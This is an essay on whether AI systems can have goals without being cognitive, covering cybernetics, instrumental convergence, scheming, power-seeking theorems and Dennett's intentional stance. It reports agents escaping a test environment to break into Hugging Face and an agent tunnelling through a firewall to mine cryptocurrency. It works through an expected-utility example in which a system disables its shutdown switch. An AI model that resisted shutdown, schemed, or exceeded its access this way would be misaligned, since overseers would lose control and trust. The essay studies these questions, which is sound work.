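# Whether attributing goals to AI systems depends on their counting as cognitive

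## The question: must a system be cognitive before it can be said to have goals?

People who explain what an AI system does often attribute a goal to it. Someone who says "The agent is trying to pass the test", for example, is explaining or predicting the system's behaviour as directed at passing the test. Many arguments that AI systems could be dangerous contain goal attributions like this one, and some critics object to them. They reply that a program cannot have a goal because it is not alive, or because it is not conscious, or because nothing inside it represents anything. This reply rests on the dependence claim, which is that a system may be said to have goals only if it is cognitive, meaning that it does what minds do, such as perceive, learn, reason or decide. Critics seldom defend this claim separately.

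An incident in July 2026 brought the dispute into the general press. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reported that the agents "came to the conclusion" that Hugging Face would have the solution to the test they had been given. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) collected reactions to how people described the episode. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the agents to a school class that secretly plans to break into the teacher's office and rewrite its answers. He granted that the agents are not human, but found it extremely hard to describe the events in other terms. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, objecting to a podcaster's vivid retelling, said that agents follow their code much as water runs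 down a slope.

Seth's comparison does not by itself show that the attribution is wrong. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) points out that almost any information-processing system can be correctly described by the task it performs, the procedure it follows, or the physical material it is made of. A full description of the procedure does not make the other descriptions false. Human neurons follow their chemistry as strictly as a program follows its code, and nobody concludes from this that humans have no goals. A critic therefore has to say how programs differ from people, and the dependence claim is meant to supply that difference.

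### Basic terms

Here, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, and a belief is how the system takes its situation to be. We can't predict much from either alone. For example, someone whose goal is to leave a room will go to the door unless they believe it is locked. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps a system's situation to its next action.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute goals and beliefs to a system using only its policy. An observer looks for an imagined environment and a success event such that no other policy would make the event more likely to happen at least once in that environment. The success event is the attributed goal, and the imagined environment, which may differ from the real one, is the attributed belief. Usually more than one such pair fits the policy.

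A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is taken to favour. The expected utility of a policy is the sum, over all outcomes, of the probability of the outcome under that policy multiplied by its utility:

EU(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × U(outcome)

Suppose a chess program's utility function assigns 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. A bold policy that wins 50% of its games, draws 30% and loses 20% has an expected utility of 0.65. A cautious policy that wins 10% and draws the rest has an expected utility of 0.55. An observer who attributes this utility function to the program expects bold play. An observer who instead attributes the simpler goal of not losing expects cautious play, since the cautious policy never loses.

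A language model on its own takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces text that specifies a tool and how to use it, and the program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" in roughly this sense, for a language model with tools that let it act on its environment and receive information from it. Because each result feeds into the next step, an agent whose first attempt fails can make another, and observers then find it natural to say it is trying. The policy in question belongs to the whole arrangement, since the same model may behave quite differently with a different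 instruction or different tools.

A mark of the cognitive is a condition that all and only cognitive processes meet. Philosophers have not agreed on one. Shevlin calls consciousness and intentionality (the property of being about something) the two traditional marks of the mental, and other writers propose being alive as a criterion.

### The critics' argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

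1. Arguments that AI systems are dangerous attribute goals to those systems.
2. Only cognitive systems have goals.
3. AI systems are not cognitive.
4. So AI systems have no goals, and the arguments that attribute goals to them fail.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) covers nearly all of this question for a general audience. The essay attributes the fear of AI to the idea of a machine that wants something, rather than one that knows a lot. Its example is Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Survival would then be an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps to reach another goal. The essay contrasts this with the view of the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo that a system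 can care about its survival only if it has a body that must keep itself going. Language models have no such body, and a chatbot's output has no bearing on whether the chatbot continues to exist. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems developing a will to live and deceiving or destroying people to avoid shutdown, "unless, of course, we tell them to."

That exception is large, because under it an instruction could lead a system with no will to live to behave as if it had one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, another sceptic quoted in the essay, goes further and says that systems with access to a person's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were only role-playing.

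Mitchell's main objection to Hinton does not depend on step 2. She says that someone sent to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. She is disputing the inference from having one goal to having further, instrumental ones. A person could accept this objection and still hold that AI systems have goals.

Other writers who deny that AI systems have minds do not take step 4 either. In a text that appears in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says that agents have no innate preferences or underlying motivations, and in the next sentence that they "accomplish goals set by humans." He still worries about whether people will be able to control them. Roberts writes in *Why AI Isn’t Conscious* that Seth attacked talk of agents that want things and also called for AI companies to massively improve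 their testing and containment.

Some of those who warn of danger word step 1 carefully. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes a tendency of models "to act as though they have goals of their own." Its example is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a connection through the company's firewall and diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency. The phrase "as though" leaves open whether the agent was cognitive. Step 1 is true of such a warning only if acting as though one has a goal counts as having one.

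### Three readings of the dependence claim

Step 2 can mean at least three things, and they support different conclusions.

On the constitutive reading, being cognitive is part of having a goal, as having been married is part of being a widow. If this is right and AI systems are not cognitive, they have no goals, however they behave. This reading makes "goal" what Shevlin calls a deep concept. Deep concepts, such as nausea, apply only where particular mechanisms are operating. Shallow concepts apply based on patterns of behaviour, and Shevlin places belief and desire towards the shallow end of the scale.

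On the evidential reading, nobody is justified in attributing a goal to a system without first showing that it is cognitive. Since this has not been shown for AI systems, it follows only that attributing goals to them is unsupported. They might still have goals.

The usage reading is a claim about the word "goal", that it is correctly used only of cognitive systems. A speaker who uses it of a non-cognitive system should choose another word, but the system still has whatever feature they were describing.

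A bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of sugar shows how the first reading can hold without the second. Whether bacteria are cognitive is disputed, but biologists can still move the sugar, watch the bacterium change course, and conclude that it swims to find sugar. If they are right and the constitutive reading is true, they have learned something about the bacterium's cognition from its goal. People can identify something without first checking what it consists in, as they did with water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

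An observer may want evidence of something like reasoning before attributing a goal to a chess program. Suppose two programs have made the same moves in every game so far, but one searches ahead through possible continuations and the other looks up replies in a stored table. The table may have no entry for a new position, so an observer who has to predict how the programs will play there has good reason to look inside them before saying that either is trying to win. The observer can want this evidence without thinking that a goal consists of reasoning.

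The thermostat case separates the constitutive reading from the usage reading. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat is cognitive, yet people say that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, and other speakers understand them and do not correct them. The usage reading therefore looks false as a report of how English speakers talk. The constitutive reading could still be true if its defender means a narrower state than the one that loose talk picks out. Theorists have never agreed about thermostats. McGregor and colleagues recount that some class them as agents, while others insist that they only behave, in some ways, as if they were. McGregor and colleagues leave the question open, because they think it is worth knowing in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent even if the sceptics are right.

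Shevlin considers the suspicion that such questions are only about words, and cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether computers can think was no more interesting than asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes "fly" but reserve "swim" for certain ways of moving through water, and neither usage affects the fluid mechanics. Shevlin largely accepts the point about capabilities, but holds that everyday mental words still matter for how people may properly treat and describe these systems.

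Some critics who appear to be arguing about a word are also making a factual claim. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says it is perhaps "an unfortunate accident of language" that one word covers both the drives of evolved creatures and the targets programmed into digital systems. He says evolved drives hold across contexts and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, while programmed targets are narrow, depend on context and bring no such impulse. Researchers can test whether a given AI system's behaviour holds steady across contexts, and the result will not depend on which word they prefer.

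Step 4, as the critics state it, follows only on the constitutive reading. Even then, "the arguments fail" follows only if those arguments rely on goals in the strict, cognitive sense. If they rely on something weaker that a system without a mind could also have, steps 2 and 3 may both be true without reducing the danger.

### Purpose without mind: the definition of 1943

The idea that one can define purpose without mentioning minds is older than the field of artificial intelligence. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, by its outputs and their relation to its inputs, leaving aside its internal structure. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict the positions of enemy aircraft. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls it central to the founding of cybernetics,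 the study of control and communication in machines and organisms.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow distinguish active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They regard a torpedo that seeks its target as intrinsically purposeful, but not a roulette wheel, which is designed to behave without purpose. Nor is a clock purposeful in this sense, because although it serves its owner's purpose, its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition.

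The torpedo steers by negative feedback. It continually measures the difference between its own position and the target's, and adjusts its course to reduce that difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way. They are not quite consistent about whether purposeful behaviour requires feedback. They say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, but they also recognise purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which happens too fast to be corrected.

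They used the idea to explain one kind of failure in both machines and people. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects again and swings more and more widely until it misses its target. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, do something strikingly similar when they carry a glass of water to the mouth. The three suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

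On this account, Seth's water running down a slope would count as passive, so the question of purpose would not arise for it. The torpedo's circuits determine its behavior just as strictly as gravity determines the water's, and Rosenblueth and colleagues say outright that teleology in their sense is not opposed to determinism. A system that does only what its code specifies could therefore resemble either the water or the torpedo.

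A definition cannot refute the constitutive reading, since a critic may answer that the three borrowed the word "purpose" for something else. They did trace the concept to people's awareness of their own voluntary actions. The evidential reading faces a harder problem, because an engineer can establish that a torpedo corrects its course towards a ship without asking whether it has a mind. The proposal met opposition at once. In their 1950 reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remark that a Professor Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the paper, including its criteria for purpose and its claim that a system may reach a final condition. It is still difficult to explain how an observer can tell what a machine's goal is without relying on the goals of the people who built it.

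Later definitions in the same spirit are stricter. Miehling and colleagues require that a system act toward some objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The thermostat does not qualify, because its response to temperature is fixed. Miehling and colleagues treat this "functional agency" as a matter of degree, attribute some of it to language models, and do not require consciousness. Such a system has autonomy in choosing means, but its goal may still be assigned by a designer, by training or by a user's instruction.

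Researchers and philosophers now disagree about what, if anything, a system needs beyond behaviour of this kind to have goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Other researchers want a measure of how far the behaviour is organised around an outcome, or evidence from interventions and the system's internal states that one goal rather than another explains what it does. John Searle held that any real mental content requires consciousness, and other philosophers require internal states that have meaning without anyone assigning it to them. Di Paolo and others in his tradition tie goals to autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces itself.

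## What a risk argument needs from an attributed goal

Under the 1943 definition, a torpedo has a purpose. An engineer who knows that purpose can predict that the torpedo will follow a ship that turns, but not that it will resist being recalled. The best-known arguments that AI systems could be dangerous need the second kind of prediction. They infer from a system's goal that it will do things nobody asked it to do, such as keeping itself running or gathering resources, so they assume more about the system than that it steers towards something.

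### From a goal to an action nobody asked for

The idea behind this inference is called instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do something to advance it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own survival.

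In steps, the inference runs:

1. The system ranks outcomes.
2. It has a model of how its actions lead to outcomes.
3. It uses the model to choose actions that lead to outcomes it ranks highly.
4. Some means, such as staying in operation, lead to highly ranked outcomes under many different rankings.
5. So a system with any of those rankings is likely to use those means, unless they cost too much or the ranking itself counts against them.

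Bostrom writes about minds and motivations, but his argument requires less than those words suggest. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had called such intermediate goals "drives". Bostrom objects to the word because it suggests "a kind of phenomenological tug on our ego". He points out that people feel no drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so serves many of their goals. Elsewhere he allows that a highly intelligent system might have nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Such a system would still need something that functioned as a ranking and a model for the five steps to apply to it.

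Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built the inference into a six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability of this at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The argument concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
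- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could, and it draws on the same model when it plans.

Carlsmith doesn't require that a system "really" plans. He notes that people dispute whether even humans do, but for his purposes it is enough that humans do something close enough to planning for others to predict them on that basis. He applies the same standard to AI systems. If any difference remains between planning and behaving just like a planner, he says, "it's not a predictively relevant one". This stipulates which systems he is discussing, but doesn't show that a system that has looked like a planner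 so far will continue to.

The standard still excludes many systems. Thermostats and balls rolling down hills don't count as agentic planners. MuZero does count, as a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes out a business plan on request isn't doing agentic planning unless it produces the plan to promote its own objectives. In 2021 Carlsmith thought it unclear whether systems like GPT-3, an early large language model, did any such planning. In a later essay from a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith says that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for dangerous power-seeking.

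No step of the inference mentions life or consciousness. If "cognitive" in the critics' argument means able to plan with a model of the world, the inference applies only to cognitive systems, and people can test whether a given AI system is one. If "cognitive" means alive or conscious, a critic who rejects the inference has to explain why a system that is neither could not rank, model and choose as steps 1 to 3 describe.

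### The shutdown example

Suppose a system completes its task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. With probability 0.3 its operators will switch it off before it finishes, and then the task fails. The system could disable the switch. This always works, but it takes effort away from the task and lowers the probability of success to 0.85. If a completed task has utility 1 and an uncompleted one 0, the expected utilities are:

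EU(carry on) = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

EU(disable the switch) = 0.85

A system that chooses by expected utility disables the switch, and would do so whenever the chance of a shutdown was above about 5.6%. At that chance, carrying on and disabling the switch both succeed 85% of the time.

The calculation used a ranking of completed tasks above uncompleted ones, a model in which a switched-off system completes nothing, an available way to prevent the shutdown, three probabilities, and a rule for choosing. It assigned no value to staying in operation for its own sake. The result would be the same if the task were translating a novel or calculating digits of pi, which makes preventing shutdown a "convergent" means.

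The system would instead leave the switch alone if the task took ten minutes and the operators were not going to decide about the switch until tomorrow. The chance that they interrupt the task would then be zero, so carrying on would give 0.9 and disabling the switch 0.85. Carlsmith gives a similar example about resources, in which a system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might benefit from hacking into more computers but would not have time.

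The goal may also cover shutdown. Suppose the system's goal is to do the task unless someone tells it to stop, and then to stop. Let a proper stop have utility 0.9, the same as the system expects from working undisturbed, and let any outcome in which it overrides a stop have utility 0. Leaving the switch alone then gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.9, while disabling it gives 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If a proper stop had utility 1 instead, stopping would be worth more than working, and the system would have a reason to provoke its operators into switching it off. So we can write down a goal that removes the incentive to disable the switch, but training may not reliably produce one.

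Weak planning also blocks the inference. If the system's model leaves out the operators, the system compares 0.9 with 0.85 and carries on without sabotage, although it will succeed only 63% of the time. Or the system may be bad at the sabotage. If half its attempts work, and the operators always switch it off after a failed attempt, its chance of success after trying is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, well below the 0.63 it would have without sabotage.

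Carlsmith makes this last kind of point at length in a later essay, where he admits that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. A risk argument has to show that a system's incentive to seek power outweighs its reasons against doing so, not just that the incentive exists. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants money she would have to spend on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid being caught. Much of the older literature could pass over these questions because it imagined an AI system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system would be unlikely to fail, and could probably find a route that none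 of its inhibitions rule out.

Melanie Mitchell's objection about the person sent to fetch coffee fits this framework. The world's resources would add almost nothing to the errand, and getting them would take a great deal of effort. Bostrom considers a goal nearly as modest, making 32 paperclips, and reaches the opposite conclusion. A system that maximises expected utility could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32 good ones. But he adds the condition that the extra checking has no relevant downside for the system. Real systems do face such downsides, and their size varies from case to case.

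### What different risk claims require

People who warn about an AI system's goals may be making quite different claims, few of which depend on the whole inference above.

| Claim about the system | What has to be true | Planning or a world model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| It did this in order to get X | X explains the act better than rival explanations do | No |
| It will do the same again in similar conditions | The pattern is stable | No |
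| It will pursue X in unfamiliar conditions | Its behaviour stays directed at X when the usual routes to X are gone | Not always, but they are the main reason to expect it |
| It is behaving well now in order to get X later | Its good behaviour depends on what it predicts people will do | Yes, both |
| It wants to hurt people | It ranks harm to people highly for its own sake | Only for harm that takes planning |

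The Alibaba agent that diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency illustrates the difference. Someone who explains the episode by a goal of acquiring resources has to rule out other explanations, such as the agent reproducing a routine common in its training data, but doesn't have to show that it planned. A security team that only wants to know whether the agent will do it again next week doesn't even need to rule out those explanations, because a routine can repeat as reliably as a plan.

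Predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar conditions is harder. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith says that many people will call a trained model goal-directed if asked, but mean only that it reliably gets high reward in situations like those of its training. They don't predict that its behaviour elsewhere will serve any one goal. This attitude is coherent, and it supports predictions of similar behaviour in similar situations, but it doesn't support the claim that the model will find a new route to its goal when someone blocks the old one. Whether successful prediction carries over to new situations is also a central difficulty for Dennett's account.

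Strategic deception requires the most from an attributed goal. Carlsmith uses "scheming" for the case in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The model's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation that it serves the plan, and the model has to be ready to stop behaving well when it no longer does. A false statement in a model's output is weak evidence of scheming, because ordinary error also produces false statements. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, a program trained to play the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar is plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because its play adapts to many situations in ways that lead to winning. But it would need to be much more goal-directed to play well only as a step towards power after training. Carlsmith suspects that the same may hold for more advanced systems, whose tasks might require less goal-directedness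 than scheming does.

Malice adds little to the danger an AI system poses. Bostrom's hypothetical system for calculating digits of pi would harm people because they could interfere with it and because it could use the matter they are made of. Searle's view that mental content requires consciousness would rule out malice in an unconscious machine, but the pi example does not depend on malice.

Researchers can test a system for planning, a model that includes its operators, and sensitivity to consequences without first settling whether it is cognitive. In the shutdown example, they could vary what the switch does. If the system disables a switch that would interrupt its task but leaves alone an identical one that would interrupt something else, its information about consequences is probably guiding what it does. If it disables both, a habit of disabling switches explains the behaviour just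 as well. The result would bear directly on whether to expect sabotage in a new setting, while proof that the system was not conscious would not help answer that question.

### Clean and messy goals

The shutdown calculation treats the goal as a separate part of the system, so someone could replace the utility function without changing the model or the rule for choosing. Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness, in which the goal is separate from a general engine for pursuing goals. He contrasts it with "messy" goal-directedness, which comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, each active in its own circumstances. In a messy system, it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith treats the distinction as a matter of degree and says he isn't fully clear on it himself.

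He places humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, often on the first attempt, which takes flexible reasoning about means. They also act out of habit, as when someone passing a biscuit jar takes one without deciding to. In a familiar setting, habits can even work better than explicit reasoning. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts may fail in another market.

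This matters for predictions about AI systems in two ways. If training gives a clean system a new goal, the system will be just as capable of pursuing it, whereas a messy system might need to change many of its habits before it could pursue a new goal effectively. A messy system may also be worse at pretending. Carlsmith imagines two people with equal abilities who work on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his horror at what he sees distracts him. An AI system whose skills and values are similarly mixed up might perform badly at tasks it carries out only as a means to something else.

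Messiness weakens the argument from a goal to a particular action, because a messy system may protect its task against interruption in one setting and not in another that looks much the same. It doesn't make a system safe, since humans are messy and some of them seek power. Carlsmith names confusion about goal-directedness, especially relying too much on the picture of agents as maximising expected utility, as one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

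### What the power-seeking theorems leave open

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the proofs don't establish the claims on which the argument for catastrophe depends. He first distinguishes claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it. And an agent that does pursue some power may not pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity.

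His main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and define the power of a state as roughly the reward the agent can expect to collect from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have. They prove that a state which leaves more options open has at least as much power as one that leaves fewer, under most ways of distributing rewards over states. Many such models represent shutdown as a single state that leads only back to itself. That state leaves almost no options open, so avoiding it is better under most reward functions.

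Suppose, for example, that a patient agent must settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, or either of two states it can reach by staying on. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four.

In reply, Thorstad replaces the model's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender might answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. But then the number of states no longer shows what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too. If the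 defender instead accepts that agents would go to Dreamland, developers can simply offer it to any agent they need to retire.

Thorstad also objects that developers do not pick reward functions at random, and that the claim that they will fail to pick a safe one needs an argument. He thinks counting possibilities proves little about an agent with even moderate moral motivation. For example, the fact that there are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. He makes a similar complaint about an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent strips resources from any region of the universe that it is indifferent to. He says it is plausible but hardly new that an agent which cares nothing for people will treat them badly, and that the question was how agents that do care about people would act.

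Some convergence remains even under very weak assumptions. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds that if an agent's desires are chosen at random, rationality still favours choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve those desires. Such choices fall well short of taking over the world. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

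These criticisms are strongest against an inference from "most possible goals" to what some future system will do. They don't affect the arithmetic of the shutdown example, which starts from a stated goal and stated options. Thorstad doesn't claim to refute the less formal arguments either, and says Carlsmith's might still support the conclusion. Carlsmith now agrees that an incentive to seek power has to be weighed against a system's other motives. So for both Thorstad and Carlsmith, whether the conclusion holds depends largely on what particular systems have been trained to favour, which options they have, and how well they plan.

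### Risk arguments that need no goals

A system can also cause harm without pursuing anything. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, since philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and the capacity to act for reasons, and nobody has shown that AI agents have these. They still conclude that the risk to people grows with a system's autonomy. They think their doubt slightly strengthens the case for caution, because it removes a possible benefit, the value of creating real agents, that might have offset the risks.

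They define autonomy as how much of what happens next the system controls. At the lowest of their five levels, a program only prints a language model's output. At the next three levels, the output determines, in turn, which branch of a program runs, which tool the program uses and with what inputs, and whether the program takes another step. At the highest level, the system writes new code and runs it. The same mistake does more damage at higher levels. A false answer on a screen misleads whoever reads it, but in a system that acts repeatedly it can lead to a wrong action, whose results feed into the next step. An agent with access to a bank account could empty it. A malicious outsider could also hijack an agent and have it send out confidential data, in which case the harmful goal belongs to a person.

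Mitchell and colleagues reached this conclusion by collecting what researchers, companies and journalists say about AI agents and sorting the benefits and risks under values such as privacy, safety and accuracy. Some of the benefits they list grow with autonomy, such as more help for users who can't do a task themselves. Their classification is based on reasoning and does not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. But the central claim is plausible without such measurements, because a system that controls more can do more damage when it goes wrong, whatever the cause.

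Their historical example involves no goal-directed machine. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. If a computer had been in charge of the response, a false reading could have started a nuclear war without anything anyone would call a motive.

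Carlsmith thinks that harm of this kind is usually easier to contain. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much damage as its present power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene. His example is nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but, unlike a power-seeking AI, isn't trying to stay where it is. This difference helps only if people have time to intervene, and in the missile case they might have had only minutes. He concedes that computer viruses and pathogens are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination is, because they spread and persist, though without the kind of agency and intelligence he has in mind.

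The two kinds of risk call for different precautions. Comparing warning systems exposed the false alarm because the fault did not change in response to being checked. A system that can plan and has the check in its model of the world might find a way around it. Developers who rely on a second safeguard therefore need to know whether the system can plan around it, and testing for that ability would help them more than deciding whether the system has a mind.

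## Attributing goals by predictive success: Dennett's intentional stance

To know whether a system will plan around a safeguard, we need some way to tell what its goals are. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) proposes that if an observer can reliably predict a system's behaviour in many kinds of situation by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, then it has those beliefs and desires. On his account, the system needs nothing further to qualify. He calls this way of treating a system the intentional stance, and he counts goals among the desires.

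### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett compares the intentional stance with two other strategies for predicting behavior. The physical stance predicts what a system will do from what it consists of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In principle the strategy works on everything, but nobody could carry out the calculation for a person.

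An observer who takes the design stance ignores what a system is made of and assumes that it will behave as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method works only while the clock functions as designed. To predict what the clock will do when it is pumped full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics.

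The intentional stance has a procedure of its own:

1. Treat the system as rational, and work out which beliefs it ought to have. As a rule of thumb, these are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has given it a chance to learn.
2. Work out which desires it ought to have. For people, the list starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and it grows to include whatever they believe will get them these things.
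3. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.
4. See whether the system does it.

Dennett's account depends on the last step, because he holds that only the success of the intentional strategy can confirm that a system has a belief or desire. He objects to astrology, which also offers rules for predicting people's behavior, because its rules don't work.

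An observer could cheat by inventing a new belief every time a prediction failed. Dennett limits this by requiring a special story for any false belief or self-destructive desire. An attribution has failed if it can be kept only by telling far-fetched stories. A later article, *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991), gives the example of a woman who didn't believe the gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil.

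Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, applies the procedure to a robotic vacuum cleaner. Its battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen. An observer supposes that the robot wants to recharge, and that it believes it is running out of power and will find its docking station in the kitchen. From this, the observer predicts that it will carry on to the kitchen. An owner who remembers leaving a bin in front of the docking station will move the bin.

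Datteri points out that the prediction also relies on an assumption of rationality, which Dennett openly declined to define. The procedure is therefore less precise than it looks. A rational robot with a low battery might go straight to the dock, or it might finish the last strip of carpet first. To predict which, the observer has to know the robot's options and how it weighs their results. The expected-utility calculations in the shutdown example used one definition of rationality to settle this, and formal versions of the stance do something similar.

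### The chess computer and the thermostat

The intentional stance works well for a chess computer. Dennett explains that the computer will not take your knight because it knows that doing so would lead to it losing its rook, and it doesn't want to lose its rook. He estimates that an observer using the stance can usually eliminate about ninety percent of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three. If the computer plays one of the three, an observer who picks among them at random has a one in three chance of being right, instead of one in thirty.

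To make this prediction, the observer needs to understand chess but not the program. The same prediction would hold for a different program of similar strength on different hardware. Someone with the source code could predict the exact move, but only by repeating much of the computer's calculation.

The thermostat is a harder case. An observer can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room has reached 20 degrees and doesn't want it any warmer. This predicts the thermostat's behaviour very well, but "the switch opens at 20 degrees" predicts it equally well and is at least as short.

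When a simpler description predicts as well, the intentional one gives the observer no new predictions. Dennett's example is a lectern described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. For the thermostat, Dennett calls the intentional description a handy and largely innocuous crutch for people who don't understand the mechanism. But someone who took the goal seriously might wrongly expect the thermostat to find another way to heat the room if the boiler broke down, when all it can do is keep closing the same switch.

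The thermostat's goal also has little content, because the same mechanism, connected to other devices, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat a camera that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Attributing the goal of keeping the room warm now supports predictions that the switch description does not, for example that the device will find a new dealer if the old one closes. The device would also be much harder to reuse for controlling trains.

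According to Dennett, real representation of the world doesn't begin at any particular point in the progression from a simple thermostat to a human being. Someone who follows him would ask how much attributing a goal to a system helps predict what simpler descriptions can't, and would expect the answer to vary from system to system.

### Why Dennett denied that goals are fictions

If observers attribute goals in order to predict, goals may seem to be convenient fictions, and some of Dennett's writing supports this reading. In a 1978 passage that Datteri quotes, Dennett called beliefs and desires "idealised fictions". Datteri takes Dennett's theory to be that the observer only treats the system as if it had them. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a later passage in which Dennett sketched what he saw as an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking,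 there are no beliefs or desires.

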